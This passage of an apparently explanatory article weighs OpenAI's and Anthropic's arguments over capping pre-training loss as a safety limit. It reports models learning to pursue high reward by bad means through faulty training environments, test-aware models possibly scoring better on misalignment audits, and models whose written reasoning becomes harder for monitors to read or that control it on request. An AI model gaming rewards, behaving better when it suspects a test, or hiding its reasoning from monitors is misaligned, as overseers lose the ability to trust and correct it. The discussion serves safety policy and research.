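Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. Fable 5.2's higher score, 179.4 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4, is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better.

### Pachocki's case for pre-training

Pachocki compares pre-training to building a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. He sees the other methods as "mostly *harnessing*" that compressor, so he thinks progress in building better compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI.

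His most striking evidence is that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76, according to overfeed.news. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

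The models that produced the mathematical results had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the results don't isolate the effect of pre-training. They are evidence, though, against the idea that reinforcement learning on an old base model would have been enough. The chess experiments also support a weaker version of Pachocki's claim, since models with lower loss scored higher before reinforcement learning and gained more from the same training. But the word "harnessing" can suggest that the later stages add little, and o3 gained more from them than GPT-4.5 did from a substantially better base model.

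Pachocki also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, doesn't lower the model's perplexity. This helps explain how o1 and o3 could improve so much without any change in loss. Reasoning helps a model work towards an answer, which is a different task from predicting the next token of a document somebody else wrote.

He wants AI companies to agree on common safety limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to go below a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A single loss figure reflects a wide range of abilities, doesn't reach a maximum as benchmark scores do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might therefore give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

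Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses of limiting pre-training loss that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to specific dangers, they miss advances outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and his co-authors think a simple limit on loss would be good, but other proposals for slowing AI development would be better.

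### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He considers it a much better guide to ability than training compute, because most recent progress has come from better algorithms. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws.

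His main objection to a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The same limit would have treated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same way.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make their losses look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, add other goals to the training objective, or leave the format of the test text slightly unfamiliar to the model. These changes need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

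Kaplan is most concerned that if companies couldn't improve their base models, they would apply more intense reinforcement learning to smaller ones, and might even move next-token training into that stage. He considers this riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for just one can teach a model to pursue a high score by bad means. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

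He supports this with results from an automated audit of four models that entered post-training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Models built on larger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may explain its better behavior. The comparison also varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that more reinforcement learning makes a model behave worse. To test that, Anthropic would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

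OpenAI is concerned that better base models could be harder to monitor. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less information for a person or program that reads it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this finding. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that pre-training will also improve the models used as monitors, and that unrestricted reinforcement learning is the greater risk.

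Better monitors would help more with reasoning that is written down but hard to follow than with reasoning that never appears in the text, because they would then have to judge a model by its actions alone. Kaplan may still be right about the overall balance of risks, but his four misalignment scores aren't enough to show it, because they provide little evidence of how either kind of model behaves when it knows how to avoid detection.

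Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees, so the evaluators could check these measurements on unreleased models.
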